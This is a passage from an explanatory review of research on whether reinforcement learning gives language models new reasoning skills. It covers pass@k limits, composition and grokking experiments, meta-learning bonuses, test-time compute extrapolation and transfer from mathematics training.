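*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares whole strategies instead of tokens. Ziheng Cheng's team took 240 questions from six benchmarks and collected 16 answers to each question from both Qwen3-14B-Base and a version of it trained with RL on mathematics. A separate language model described the main strategy of each answer and grouped answers with matching strategies. The answers were not labeled by source.

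The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. On one coding question, the base model used three methods, while all 16 RL answers used a binary search through a sorted list. Yet 12.7% of the RL answers (487 of 3,840) used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another coding question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL answers used a faster binary search.

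Sixteen answers from the base model are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of being missing from all 16, and one that it uses in 1% has an 85% chance. A second batch of base-model answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and without knowing how many, readers can't take the 12.7% as a sign of invention.

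#### How reweighting can widen coverage

The team's theory shows that RL could produce both results without inventing anything. In the model of strategy choice described earlier, training on some problems changes the choice of strategy on similar ones. In the limit, the RL model keeps only the strategies that training favoured, in the same proportions as before. If the model carries out every valid strategy correctly, its chance of solving a new problem becomes

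the base model's probability for strategies that are both favoured and valid ÷ its probability for all favoured strategies

For example, suppose reinforcement learning makes a model choose only from a set of favoured strategies. On one problem, the base model chooses these strategies 1% of the time, and a tenth of those choices are a strategy that works. Training raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 10%, and pass@256 from 23% to nearly 100%. On another problem, the base model has a 2% chance of choosing the only valid strategy, but that strategy isn't among the favoured ones, so training reduces the chance of success to zero and pass@256 from 99% to zero. A benchmark's coverage rises or falls depending on which kind of problem is more common.

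The team proves a version of this for whole benchmarks. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, must fall by more than 10 points if at least 20% of problems lose every valid strategy and the base model's success rate was 0.29% or less on at most 5% of problems. They also prove that coverage must rise when enough problems start with almost no chance of success and nearly all end up with a success rate above 0.29%.

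The experiments went both ways:

| Model and test | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@1024 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma-3-12B, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

The AIME changes are too small to mean much. Each comes from two problems, and three of those four problems had only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. BoxNet, a task that requires planning how to move boxes to their targets, gives stronger evidence because it has 100 problems and larger changes. Gemma solved 14 more of them after RL but became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve, so its coverage rose while its pass@1 fell. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma went from 0 correct answers in 1,024 attempts to 749.

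Training on mathematics can widen coverage even on planning problems. The theory explains how reweighting might do this, but BoxNet doesn't seem to meet the conditions for a guaranteed gain, because Qwen still failed 49 of the 100 problems in all 1,024 attempts. The improvement could come from using rare strategies more often, better execution, or something new.

### What pass@k can establish

When a base model solves a problem with valid reasoning within a few hundred attempts, the solution was possible without RL. Pass@k is good evidence of this, especially when a program checks the whole solution or someone reads it.

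Failure is much harder to interpret. After 1,024 failed attempts, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 0.29% at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also depends on how researchers sample. Yue's and Zhang's teams both chose each token only from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. This rules out any solution that needs a token outside that group, however many attempts the model makes, even though the model gives that solution some probability. A different opening can also change the result, as "Alright" did.

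Unless sampling excludes unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so it would eventually produce a correct proof by chance, as random typing would. Whether a model already "has" a solution therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed. At a 1% success rate, a model needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with about 690,000 at a rate of one in a million. Mathematically, RL that raises either rate to 50% only reweights the model's outputs, but for most users the increase from one in a million would be a new ability.

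Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. Picking one correct answer out of 256 takes up to eight bits of information, which the checker supplies in a pass@256 test. A user without a checker can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. RL uses a checker during training so that the finished model can give the right answer more often without one.

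## Does reinforcement learning teach new skills?

In the strict sense, RL has taught a model a new skill if the trained model solves problems that the base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts, using a procedure the base model did not use. Higher accuracy alone doesn't meet this standard, because the model may be following its old procedure with fewer mistakes. A new procedure alone isn't enough either if the base model could already solve the same problems another way.

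Researchers often judge whether a skill is new only by checking whether the base model fails. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, treat a problem as out of reach if a model fails all 128 attempts, and as within reach if it succeeds at least one time in eight. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also require a new strategy that combines abilities the model already has. Nearly all the positive results involve this kind of combination, called composition. RL can improve composition by making each step more reliable or by teaching the model to link steps, but only the second looks like a new skill.

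### More reliable steps

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. If RL raises each step to 95%, the solution succeeds about 60% of the time. Raising accuracy per step by about a third therefore raises accuracy on the whole problem 21-fold.

| Steps in the solution | Success at 70% per step | Success at 95% per step | Attempts for an even chance at 70% per step |
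|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 77% | 4 |
| 10 | 3% | 60% | 25 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 36% | about 870 |
| 30 | 0.002% | 21% | about 31,000 |

The original model could solve a ten-step problem within a few dozen attempts, but it would almost never solve a thirty-step one. RL would therefore seem to have created an ability on the longer problem, although it changes the model in the same way in both cases, by making an existing skill reliable.

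Wang's team tested this account on four invented systems of algebra. In one of them, letters stand for the digits of base-7 numbers, so FWD (ad) means +3, BACK (ef) means −33, and combining them gives −30, or BACK (ec). They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, 22.6% rose above the one-in-eight threshold, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps correlated with its accuracy on the whole problem, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

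Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but their threshold is too loose to show that. A model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a success rate of 2.3%. In their worked example, five steps that each succeed 30% of the time give an overall success rate of 0.24%, which they class as out of reach. A model with that rate has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Given enough attempts, the model could probably have solved some of the problems that RL appeared to unlock without RL training.

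Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen had few such losses.

### Learning to link the steps

Wang's models improved on long problems after being trained only on single steps, so they must already have been able to work through a chain of steps. Yuan's team built a task in which the model seemed to lack this ability.

The task uses 25 functions that transform a string of letters. They have meaningless names, such as func_16, which deletes repeated neighbouring letters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The team then trained the model on its own correct solutions, with the definitions removed from the prompts, so it had to remember each function. In the second stage, the model practised on some of the functions, and the team tested it on nested calls of the others,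 such as func_2(func_16(x)).

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | about 27% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The model trained by RL on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, but when functions were nested, it usually ignored the nesting or misread it. If its accuracy had depended only on how reliably it applied each function, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. RL on pairs seems to have changed the model's procedure. Afterwards, the model stopped ignoring the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly. It also solved about 15% of problems with four nested functions, which it had never practised.

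Training also changed coverage. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, which is the pattern Yue's team found on standard benchmarks. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a gain on the hard ones.

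The ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned Countdown's basic steps solved about 17% of three-number problems. RL on nested string functions raised this to 35% without any RL on Countdown, while RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had practised nested functions but not Countdown's basic steps failed completely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied RL on Countdown directly, representing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Their models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised with and with new tree shapes, which suggests that they were reusing sub-calculations. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and had lasting trouble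 with some lopsided ones.

Another possible explanation for Yuan's result is that RL restored a skill Llama already had. Llama's pretraining code presumably included many nested function calls. Training it on 116,000 solutions to single-function problems may have taught it to use only one function per problem, and RL on pairs of functions may have undone that. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with the definitions provided would help show how much of the skill it had before this training.

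Two later studies also attribute more of the skill to fine-tuning. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part depends on the previous result. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, but brought no improvement when the data included only separate parts, even though the model could solve each one. In the program-writing experiments in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), a handful of fine-tuning examples that allowed no shortcut taught the model to combine operations. RL preserved that ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. The studies disagree about whether RL can extend a skill to longer chains, but both found that the model needed to see some combinations before RL began. Yuan's model may have seen such combinations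 during pretraining.

The choice of RL problems also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately doesn't reliably improve combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary problems by joining them in pairs, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. The gains are large, but models that already solve 40% or more of the chains are mostly becoming more reliable at something they can already do.

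*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles and then applied RL. The RL stage improved coverage on a hard mathematics benchmark, adding 6 points to pass@32, as the model strung calculating and checking steps into longer chains. RL also made the model less likely to propose hypotheses or backtrack. A bonus for unusual correct solutions restored some of that behaviour and added another 7 points.

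### Long failure, then sudden success

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, was an early argument that RL runs had been too short. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by Sun, Cao and colleagues, this training expanded what the model could solve on tasks where it had started out poorly, specifically puzzles built from letters in a two-dimensional layout. But the starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the broad mix of training tasks makes it hard to tell where a new ability came from.

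For a cleaner test, Sun's team used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game. The player builds a factory that sorts robots carrying strips of coloured tape. The factory has only two kinds of working part, one that reads and removes the colour at the front of the tape and one that adds a colour at the end. The researchers invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so a model could not have memorised the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

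Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each. If the puzzles are about equally hard, those 12,800 failures imply a success rate below about 0.02%. The model learned nothing from ordinary GRPO because every rollout failed.

The team then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a factory passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still very rare. After the team switched back to a pass/fail reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The model also solved the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for generalisation that appears abruptly after long training.

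The sudden jump is weaker evidence of a new skill than it looks, because a model that is only reweighting strategies it already has can also improve suddenly after a long plateau. Ziheng Cheng's team derived an equation for an idealised case of this reweighting, in which progress is extremely slow while the working strategy is rare. If the strategy's probability starts at 0.01% and ends at 99%, the model spends about 98% of the training time below 1%.

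Better evidence for a new skill comes from a model that learned to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar language after its base model had failed at them 12,800 times. The model needed partial credit before it could learn from pass/fail rewards. But on a harder family of puzzles, Sun and colleagues found that the partial-credit score rose a little and then stalled, without a single complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were of the right kind. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, while practice on similarly difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary digits left the model stuck at a low score.

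In another experiment, the same model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. RL on six separate skills, such as handling gravity or a moving box, raised accuracy on several unseen combinations from near zero to between 60% and 70%. *OMEGA* (2025) found much weaker results on mathematics problems. Models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can combine two skills by merging two pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may require a new plan. Neither study found much success on problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising the special starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat, where accuracy stayed near zero.

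### Shortcuts the base model hardly ever wrote

Those experiments show more about which problems a model can solve than about how it solves them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tracked the procedure a model uses. They pretrained a small model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every rewrite it produced. They then trained it with RL, rewarding only correct final answers.

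During reinforcement learning, the model first became more reliable at single rewrites. Later it began to merge several rewrites into one valid step, either by collapsing a sequence or by doing independent rewrites at once. It reused these shortcuts until they became a stable part of its method, and it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely could, even with far more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions helped at first but soon levelled off, because the model also produced many invalid shortcuts.

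Qwen3-4B showed a similar effect after the researchers trained it to simplify circuits of logical operations. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find valid shortened solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on one pattern that training had never required.

These shortcuts come closest to a new skill in the strict sense, since taking one valid step in place of several is a different procedure. A sceptic can still object that the model occasionally took such shortcuts before RL, and that each one abbreviates steps it could already perform. Abdulsalam and colleagues partly agree, describing the base model as supplying weak ingredients that RL builds into reliable strategies. In their small model, shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had already organised the single rewrites into usable procedures.

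### Rare moves in chess

In chess, researchers can see which choices RL changes, because each position has a limited number of legal moves and they can estimate the probability a model gives each one. Shen and colleagues did this for one of their 50-million-parameter models, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. They compared the fine-tuned model with checkpoints from the 750 steps of RL that followed.

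On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This mix of effects helps explain why RL raised pass@1 much more consistently than pass@16.

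In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the right move the most likely, although another wrong move still had substantial probability.

Shen's team also tested whether RL had only sharpened the model's existing preferences by raising its probabilities to a fixed power, as Karan and Du's method does. After 750 steps, the best single power accounted for only 17% of the difference between the models before and after RL. When each position was given its own power, the median was 49%. So, at least in this model, RL did more than make the moves it already favoured more likely by a fixed rule.

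However, the model can already find a move with a probability just under 5%, since it would turn up at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time. The threshold matters more for a whole puzzle, which requires every move to be right. If a solution has three moves and each has a 4% chance, the model will find all three about once in 16,000 attempts. Raising each chance to 50% makes that one in eight. Wang's account involves the same multiplication, although here the unreliable steps are choices of move.

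Judging by the reasoning traces, the models' method changed less than the move probabilities might suggest. During RL, the models considered more alternatives and proposed better moves, but they did not look further ahead. Even after 1,000 training steps, few traces contained a correct line four moves deep.

### Just beyond what the model can do

These mixed results make more sense when problem difficulty is measured against what the model learned in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, each needing between 2 and 10 operations. They then applied GRPO with 200,000 samples from different ranges of difficulty. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a solution only if every intermediate step and the final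 answer were correct.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on harder problems with 11 to 14 operations, some of which the base model could still solve within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not bring comparable gains.

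Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the two sides. Yue's team tested models on mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan's and Sun's teams used tasks that pretraining barely touches. The explanation is convincing about coverage, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning teaches new procedures. Problems with 15 operations need the same kinds of steps as problems with 10, so carrying out those steps more reliably could account for much of the gain.

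The model must also already have the component skills. In another experiment, the team used the same arithmetic in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. When one setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL could not carry the skill over to it, even though half the RL problems used that setting. When simple two-operation examples from that setting made up 1% of the data, RL succeeded on problems with up to 20 operations. If that 1% refers to tokens, it is about 100 million of them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar result. A model fine-tuned on two basic skills separately, then trained with RL on tasks that needed both, generalised better than one that started with fine-tuning on the combined task.

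Mid-training can teach a model component skills it lacks and bring harder problems within reach. Zhang's team used some of the compute to continue pretraining on problems near the model's limit, and the rest for RL. The model scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than with RL alone.

The right level of difficulty also changes as the model learns. The team recommends retesting the problem pool during training and choosing problems the model fails on one attempt but solves within several. Microsoft's filter for MAI-Thinking-1 was similar. Such a filter excludes any problem the model has never solved until progress on other problems, partial credit or worked examples have made it solvable.

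Training must also last long enough for that to happen, and some of the negative results could come from runs that were too short. Yue's team saw coverage fall in a run of only 450 steps. In Sun's experiment, the model kept failing for about that many steps after the partial-credit stage before it learned to solve the puzzles.

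## Does reinforcement learning teach general ways of reasoning and learning?

The skills in the last section each applied to one kind of problem, such as nested functions or chess puzzles. RL might also teach a broader way of working that helps on problems unlike any the model has practised. Researchers call this meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks and learns a procedure for handling new ones.

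A robot that practises in a single maze learns the route. If every training session instead puts it in a new maze and lets it try several times while remembering its earlier tries, it earns the most reward by learning how to explore. After training, it will improve from one try to the next in a maze it has never seen, even though its parameters no longer change.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats reasoning in the same way. Each problem corresponds to a new maze, the written reasoning is a series of attempts, which the paper calls episodes, and the text so far is the memory. A model that drops a failed approach and starts another is learning about the problem as it writes. If RL trains such a procedure, longer reasoning should keep helping even past the lengths used in training, and the procedure should be useful outside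 the subjects the model trained on.

### Rewarding progress within an answer

With a pass/fail reward, a solution that gets closer with every episode earns no more than one that wanders for 10,000 tokens and then stumbles on the result. Qu's team captures the difference with cumulative regret. After each episode, they stop the model, make it answer at once and record its chance of being right. Then they add up the shortfalls:

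regret = sum over episodes of (best achievable chance − chance if the model answers now)

The best achievable chance belongs to an ideal model that nobody has, so in their measurements they set it to 100%.

Suppose two models both reach 80% accuracy after four episodes. The first scores 20%, 40% and 60% along the way, while the second stays at 20% until the last episode. Their regrets are 2.0 and 2.6. A user who stopped them after three episodes would get 60% accuracy from the first and 20% from the second.

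To lower regret, the team adds a bonus for progress, defined as the change in the model's chance of success over an episode. In the RL version, they cut a rollout at a random point and generate a group of continuations, half of which answer immediately while the rest keep reasoning. Comparing rewards within the group then favours more reasoning only where it leads to a higher reward than stopping.

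The table gives average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | Ordinary GRPO | With progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe the gain as two to three times that of ordinary RL, but the bonus itself adds about one point. Both starting models had already learned from RL or from an RL-trained teacher, which left less to gain. The saving in tokens is more impressive. The model with the bonus matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, which used 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens. By contrast, a plain length penalty lowered DeepScaleR's score by 3.7 points. The bonus needs extra rollouts in training, and the team did not equalise total compute.

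The team's reason for such a bonus came from examining a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They divided its reasoning into episodes, counting a new one whenever it wrote a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively". Accuracy rose with each episode in answers that had 6 to 10, but in answers with 41 to 45, further episodes didn't help and sometimes hurt. For the same compute, a majority vote over several answers from shorter reasoning was more accurate than these long answers. The team attributes this to pass/fail rewards, but the model had only imitated R1's solutions and had no RL of its own, so the imitation may be the cause.

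During training, the researchers capped answers at 16,384 tokens. When they forced the models to continue to 32,768, the one with the bonus still had the lowest regret per token. This is only limited evidence that it kept improving, because the measure averages over the whole answer. If a model averages 30% accuracy over its first 16,384 tokens and then stays at 40%, its regret per token falls from 0.70 to 0.65 by the end, although it has stopped improving.

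### Habits that come before RL

A bonus or reward can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows sometimes. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same RL recipe for 250 steps on Countdown, the number game from the last section.

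Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more often correct. It finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached about 30%. Before RL, Qwen showed all four habits more often than both this Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter one, which also backtracked little.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team trained Llama to imitate examples that contained them before running RL. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer, as long as the reasoning showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at roughly 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help. The team also continued Llama's pretraining on web mathematics chosen for these habits, and Llama again caught up with Qwen.

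This is good evidence that pretraining supplies much of what looks like a product of RL. When the examples contained all four habits, RL selected among them, strengthening checking and backtracking while the other two faded. Countdown suits trial and error, so RL on another task might have kept a different pair. Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether the habits learned on Countdown help elsewhere. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and just tried one combination after another. Counting phrases such as "let's verify" would miss that kind of checking.

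Llama models can pick up these habits during RL. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) shows examples of checking and backtracking from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after RL, with no imitation stage in between. That model is larger and had already been through instruction training, and a few examples can't show how often it checked or backtracked before RL. Still, the examples are evidence against reading Gandhi's result as showing a strict requirement.

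*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) proposes a training recipe based on the idea that habits such as checking and backtracking can transfer between subjects. The recipe starts with RL on mathematics, where these habits develop readily, and then uses RL on a mixture of subjects to adapt them. The need for this second stage suggests that a habit learned in mathematics may not suit other work without adaptation.

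### When longer reasoning helps

Checking is useful only if the model can do it well. In *e3* (2025), Setlur, Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple account of search. The model tries up to k times within a single answer and recognises a correct result, so its chance of success rises with k just as pass@k does. A model that can't recognise a correct result gains nothing from the extra attempts.

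In Countdown, checking a proposed equation is much easier than finding one. After RL with a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B continued to solve more Countdown problems as its token budget grew to 8 to 16 times that limit. In multiplication of long numbers, however, the model was poor at checking its own products, and 16 times more tokens improved accuracy by at most two points. When the team first taught it to check multiplication by imitating a stronger model's work, longer reasoning helped there too.

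Setlur and colleagues also explain why RL lengthens the search. When a short answer is wrong, the update makes all of its tokens less likely, including the one that ends the answer. Some of the lost probability shifts to tokens that continue the answer, such as "Wait". The team tested this by ignoring wrong answers during training. The number of attempts per answer stopped growing, and accuracy was worse.

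The token limit during training matters for the same reason. A limit of 4,000 tokens penalized long searches before they could succeed, and a model trained that way did no better when its limit at test time rose from 8,000 to 32,000. Starting training with a limit of 16,000 made learning harder. The best results on the 2025 AIME with 32,000 tokens came from training with a limit of 8,000 on easy problems only, even though AIME problems are hard. Training on harder problems at that limit led the model to stop searching early.

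The full recipe starts with easy problems and a limit of 8,000 tokens, then moves to harder problems and a limit of 16,000. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from 35.5% to 43.8%, and accuracy kept rising up to 32,000 tokens, twice the training limit. Most of the other open models the team tested gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Two of the claims about this model are too strong. Setlur's team mentions that Qwen3's post-training used outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens, so the model may have been returning to output lengths it had already been trained on instead of reaching new ones. The Countdown result is less open to this objection. The team also takes a higher pass@32 as a sign that RL did more than sharpen what the model could already do, but pass@32 on AIME rose only from 65.2% to 67.2%, which is less than one problem out of 30.

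### Gains beyond the training limit in newer models

In November 2026, James Tillman generalized this difference in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. He separates models that benefit from extra compute only up to the most they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond that amount. He calls the second ability "compute extrapolation".

A single enormous task would distort a definition based on the largest training task, so he uses a threshold N, set so that tasks that each took no more than N make up 99% of the training compute. He then describes extrapolation with a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the gain past N divided by the gain the earlier trend predicted. If a model scores 60% at N and 70% at ten times N, where the trend predicted 80%, its slope is 0.5.

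Tillman thinks o1 and R1 extrapolated little or not at all, and that AI companies began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily tell whether it is getting closer. This agrees with Setlur's result on multiplication. The flat curves of open models in 2025 also fit his account of the earlier period.

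For newer models, the best public evidence comes from cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that success rates rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and the latest models scored even higher with over 100 million. Ten million tokens is almost 80 times the longest answer that Microsoft allowed in the RL run for MAI-Thinking-1.

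But these models come from different companies, which don't publish how long their training tasks ran, so outsiders can't determine N. In another set of tests, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, AISI gave models a tool that condenses their history to fit a fixed context window. Such a long run may consist of many stretches, each no longer than the ones in training. The model would then be extrapolating in how it continues a project from one stretch to the next, rather than in how long it can reason within a single stretch.

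METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sees some reason to believe that new models improve most at high spending, reaching scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. That would support Epoch AI's objection to Ord that some gains from training have no equivalent in test-time compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a less dramatic pattern, with performance levelling off past some number of tokens in every release period it covers. Both can be true if that plateau rises with each generation of models, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the rise is due to RL, since pretraining and the tools around the model improved too.

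### What training on many tasks is for

In the February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei whether RL was supposed to teach skills or meta-learning, and pointed out that whole companies now build environments in which models practise using Slack or a particular programming interface. Paraphrasing an objection from the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, Patel argued that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need a custom environment to learn Excel. He also asked why anyone would build these environments if models will soon learn on the job.

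Amodei answered with an analogy to pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text, perhaps a billion words, and getting better at that text did little for other kinds. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. He recalled that it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had trained it to do. RL began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now expanding to many other tasks. In his view, an office environment is one more sample from a wide range, and the purpose was never "to teach the model every possible skill".

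The analogy is reasonable but doesn't prove much. GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so the breadth of its training data wasn't the only change. Web text already existed in enormous variety, while somebody has to build the tools, tasks and checker for every RL environment. RL might need far less variety because it starts from a model that already generalises, but it might also never get enough.

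Patel's dilemma is also weak because it assumes that building environments and learning on the job are alternatives. In meta-learning, training in many mazes is what produces a robot that can explore. Amodei suggested something similar when he placed pretraining and RL between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, slow, inefficient training could produce a model that learns quickly.

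Whether reinforcement learning teaches general ways of reasoning and learning depends on how developers build the environments. A copy of Slack that works the same way in every rollout rewards the model for memorising Slack. If the commands changed between rollouts, memorising them would be useless, and the model would have to find out how an unfamiliar program works. Patel's suspicion is fair for fixed environments, which companies have a commercial reason to build because their customers use the real Slack.

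The two positions make different predictions about software that has no training environment, such as a particular accounting program. If Amodei is right, a model should succeed more often with the program as training covers more kinds of other software, even if the total number of rollouts stays the same. On the sceptical view behind Patel's question, success should stay at about its level after pretraining, except on steps that the program shares with software the model has practised on, and a large improvement would require an environment built for the program.

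Patel also pointed out that Amodei was most confident about tasks with checkable results, which seems at odds with a belief in broad generalisation. Amodei replied that he already saw substantial generalisation from checkable to uncheckable tasks, though he gave no figures. He still had doubts about work such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel.

### Transfer from mathematics

Researchers have mostly tested transfer by training models on mathematics and measuring their performance on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that many had improved in mathematics but not elsewhere. Models trained with RL transferred their gains better than models trained by imitation. Because the models also differed in many other ways, the team ran a controlled comparison, training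 two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL from the problems' answers, and the other imitated a larger Qwen model's solutions.

| Benchmark | Base model | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
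| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

The model trained with RL improved on all of these tests, and its gains in science and coding are large for a model that practised only mathematics. The planning gain is more doubtful evidence because imitation raised the score just as much, yet it makes up about two-thirds of RL's total gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. The base model's planning score of 10.7% may reflect a failure to present answers properly, which almost any training would fix. HaluEval mostly asks for a yes or no, so the drop to 2.3%, far below guessing, probably reflects answers in the wrong form more than lost knowledge.

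Raw scores are a better guide here than Huan and colleagues' transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. A second copy, trained by imitation on solutions without long reasoning, scored 742 on this index for other reasoning tasks, against 80 for the RL model. Its score was so high because it had barely improved in mathematics, which made the denominator tiny.

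The team's explanation is that RL changes the model less than imitation does. After RL, the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the base model's, and the words whose ranking changed most were connectives such as "But" and "So". This fits Zhang's finding that a small number of decisive tokens account for most of RL's gain. The evidence from internal activations is less convincing. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift in activations was almost the same after RL (36.9) as after imitation (38.2), although the scores were very different.

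In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* repeated this kind of experiment with a second model family. Ziheng Cheng's team gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same mathematics training as Qwen3-14B-Base, using problems from Huan's project. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

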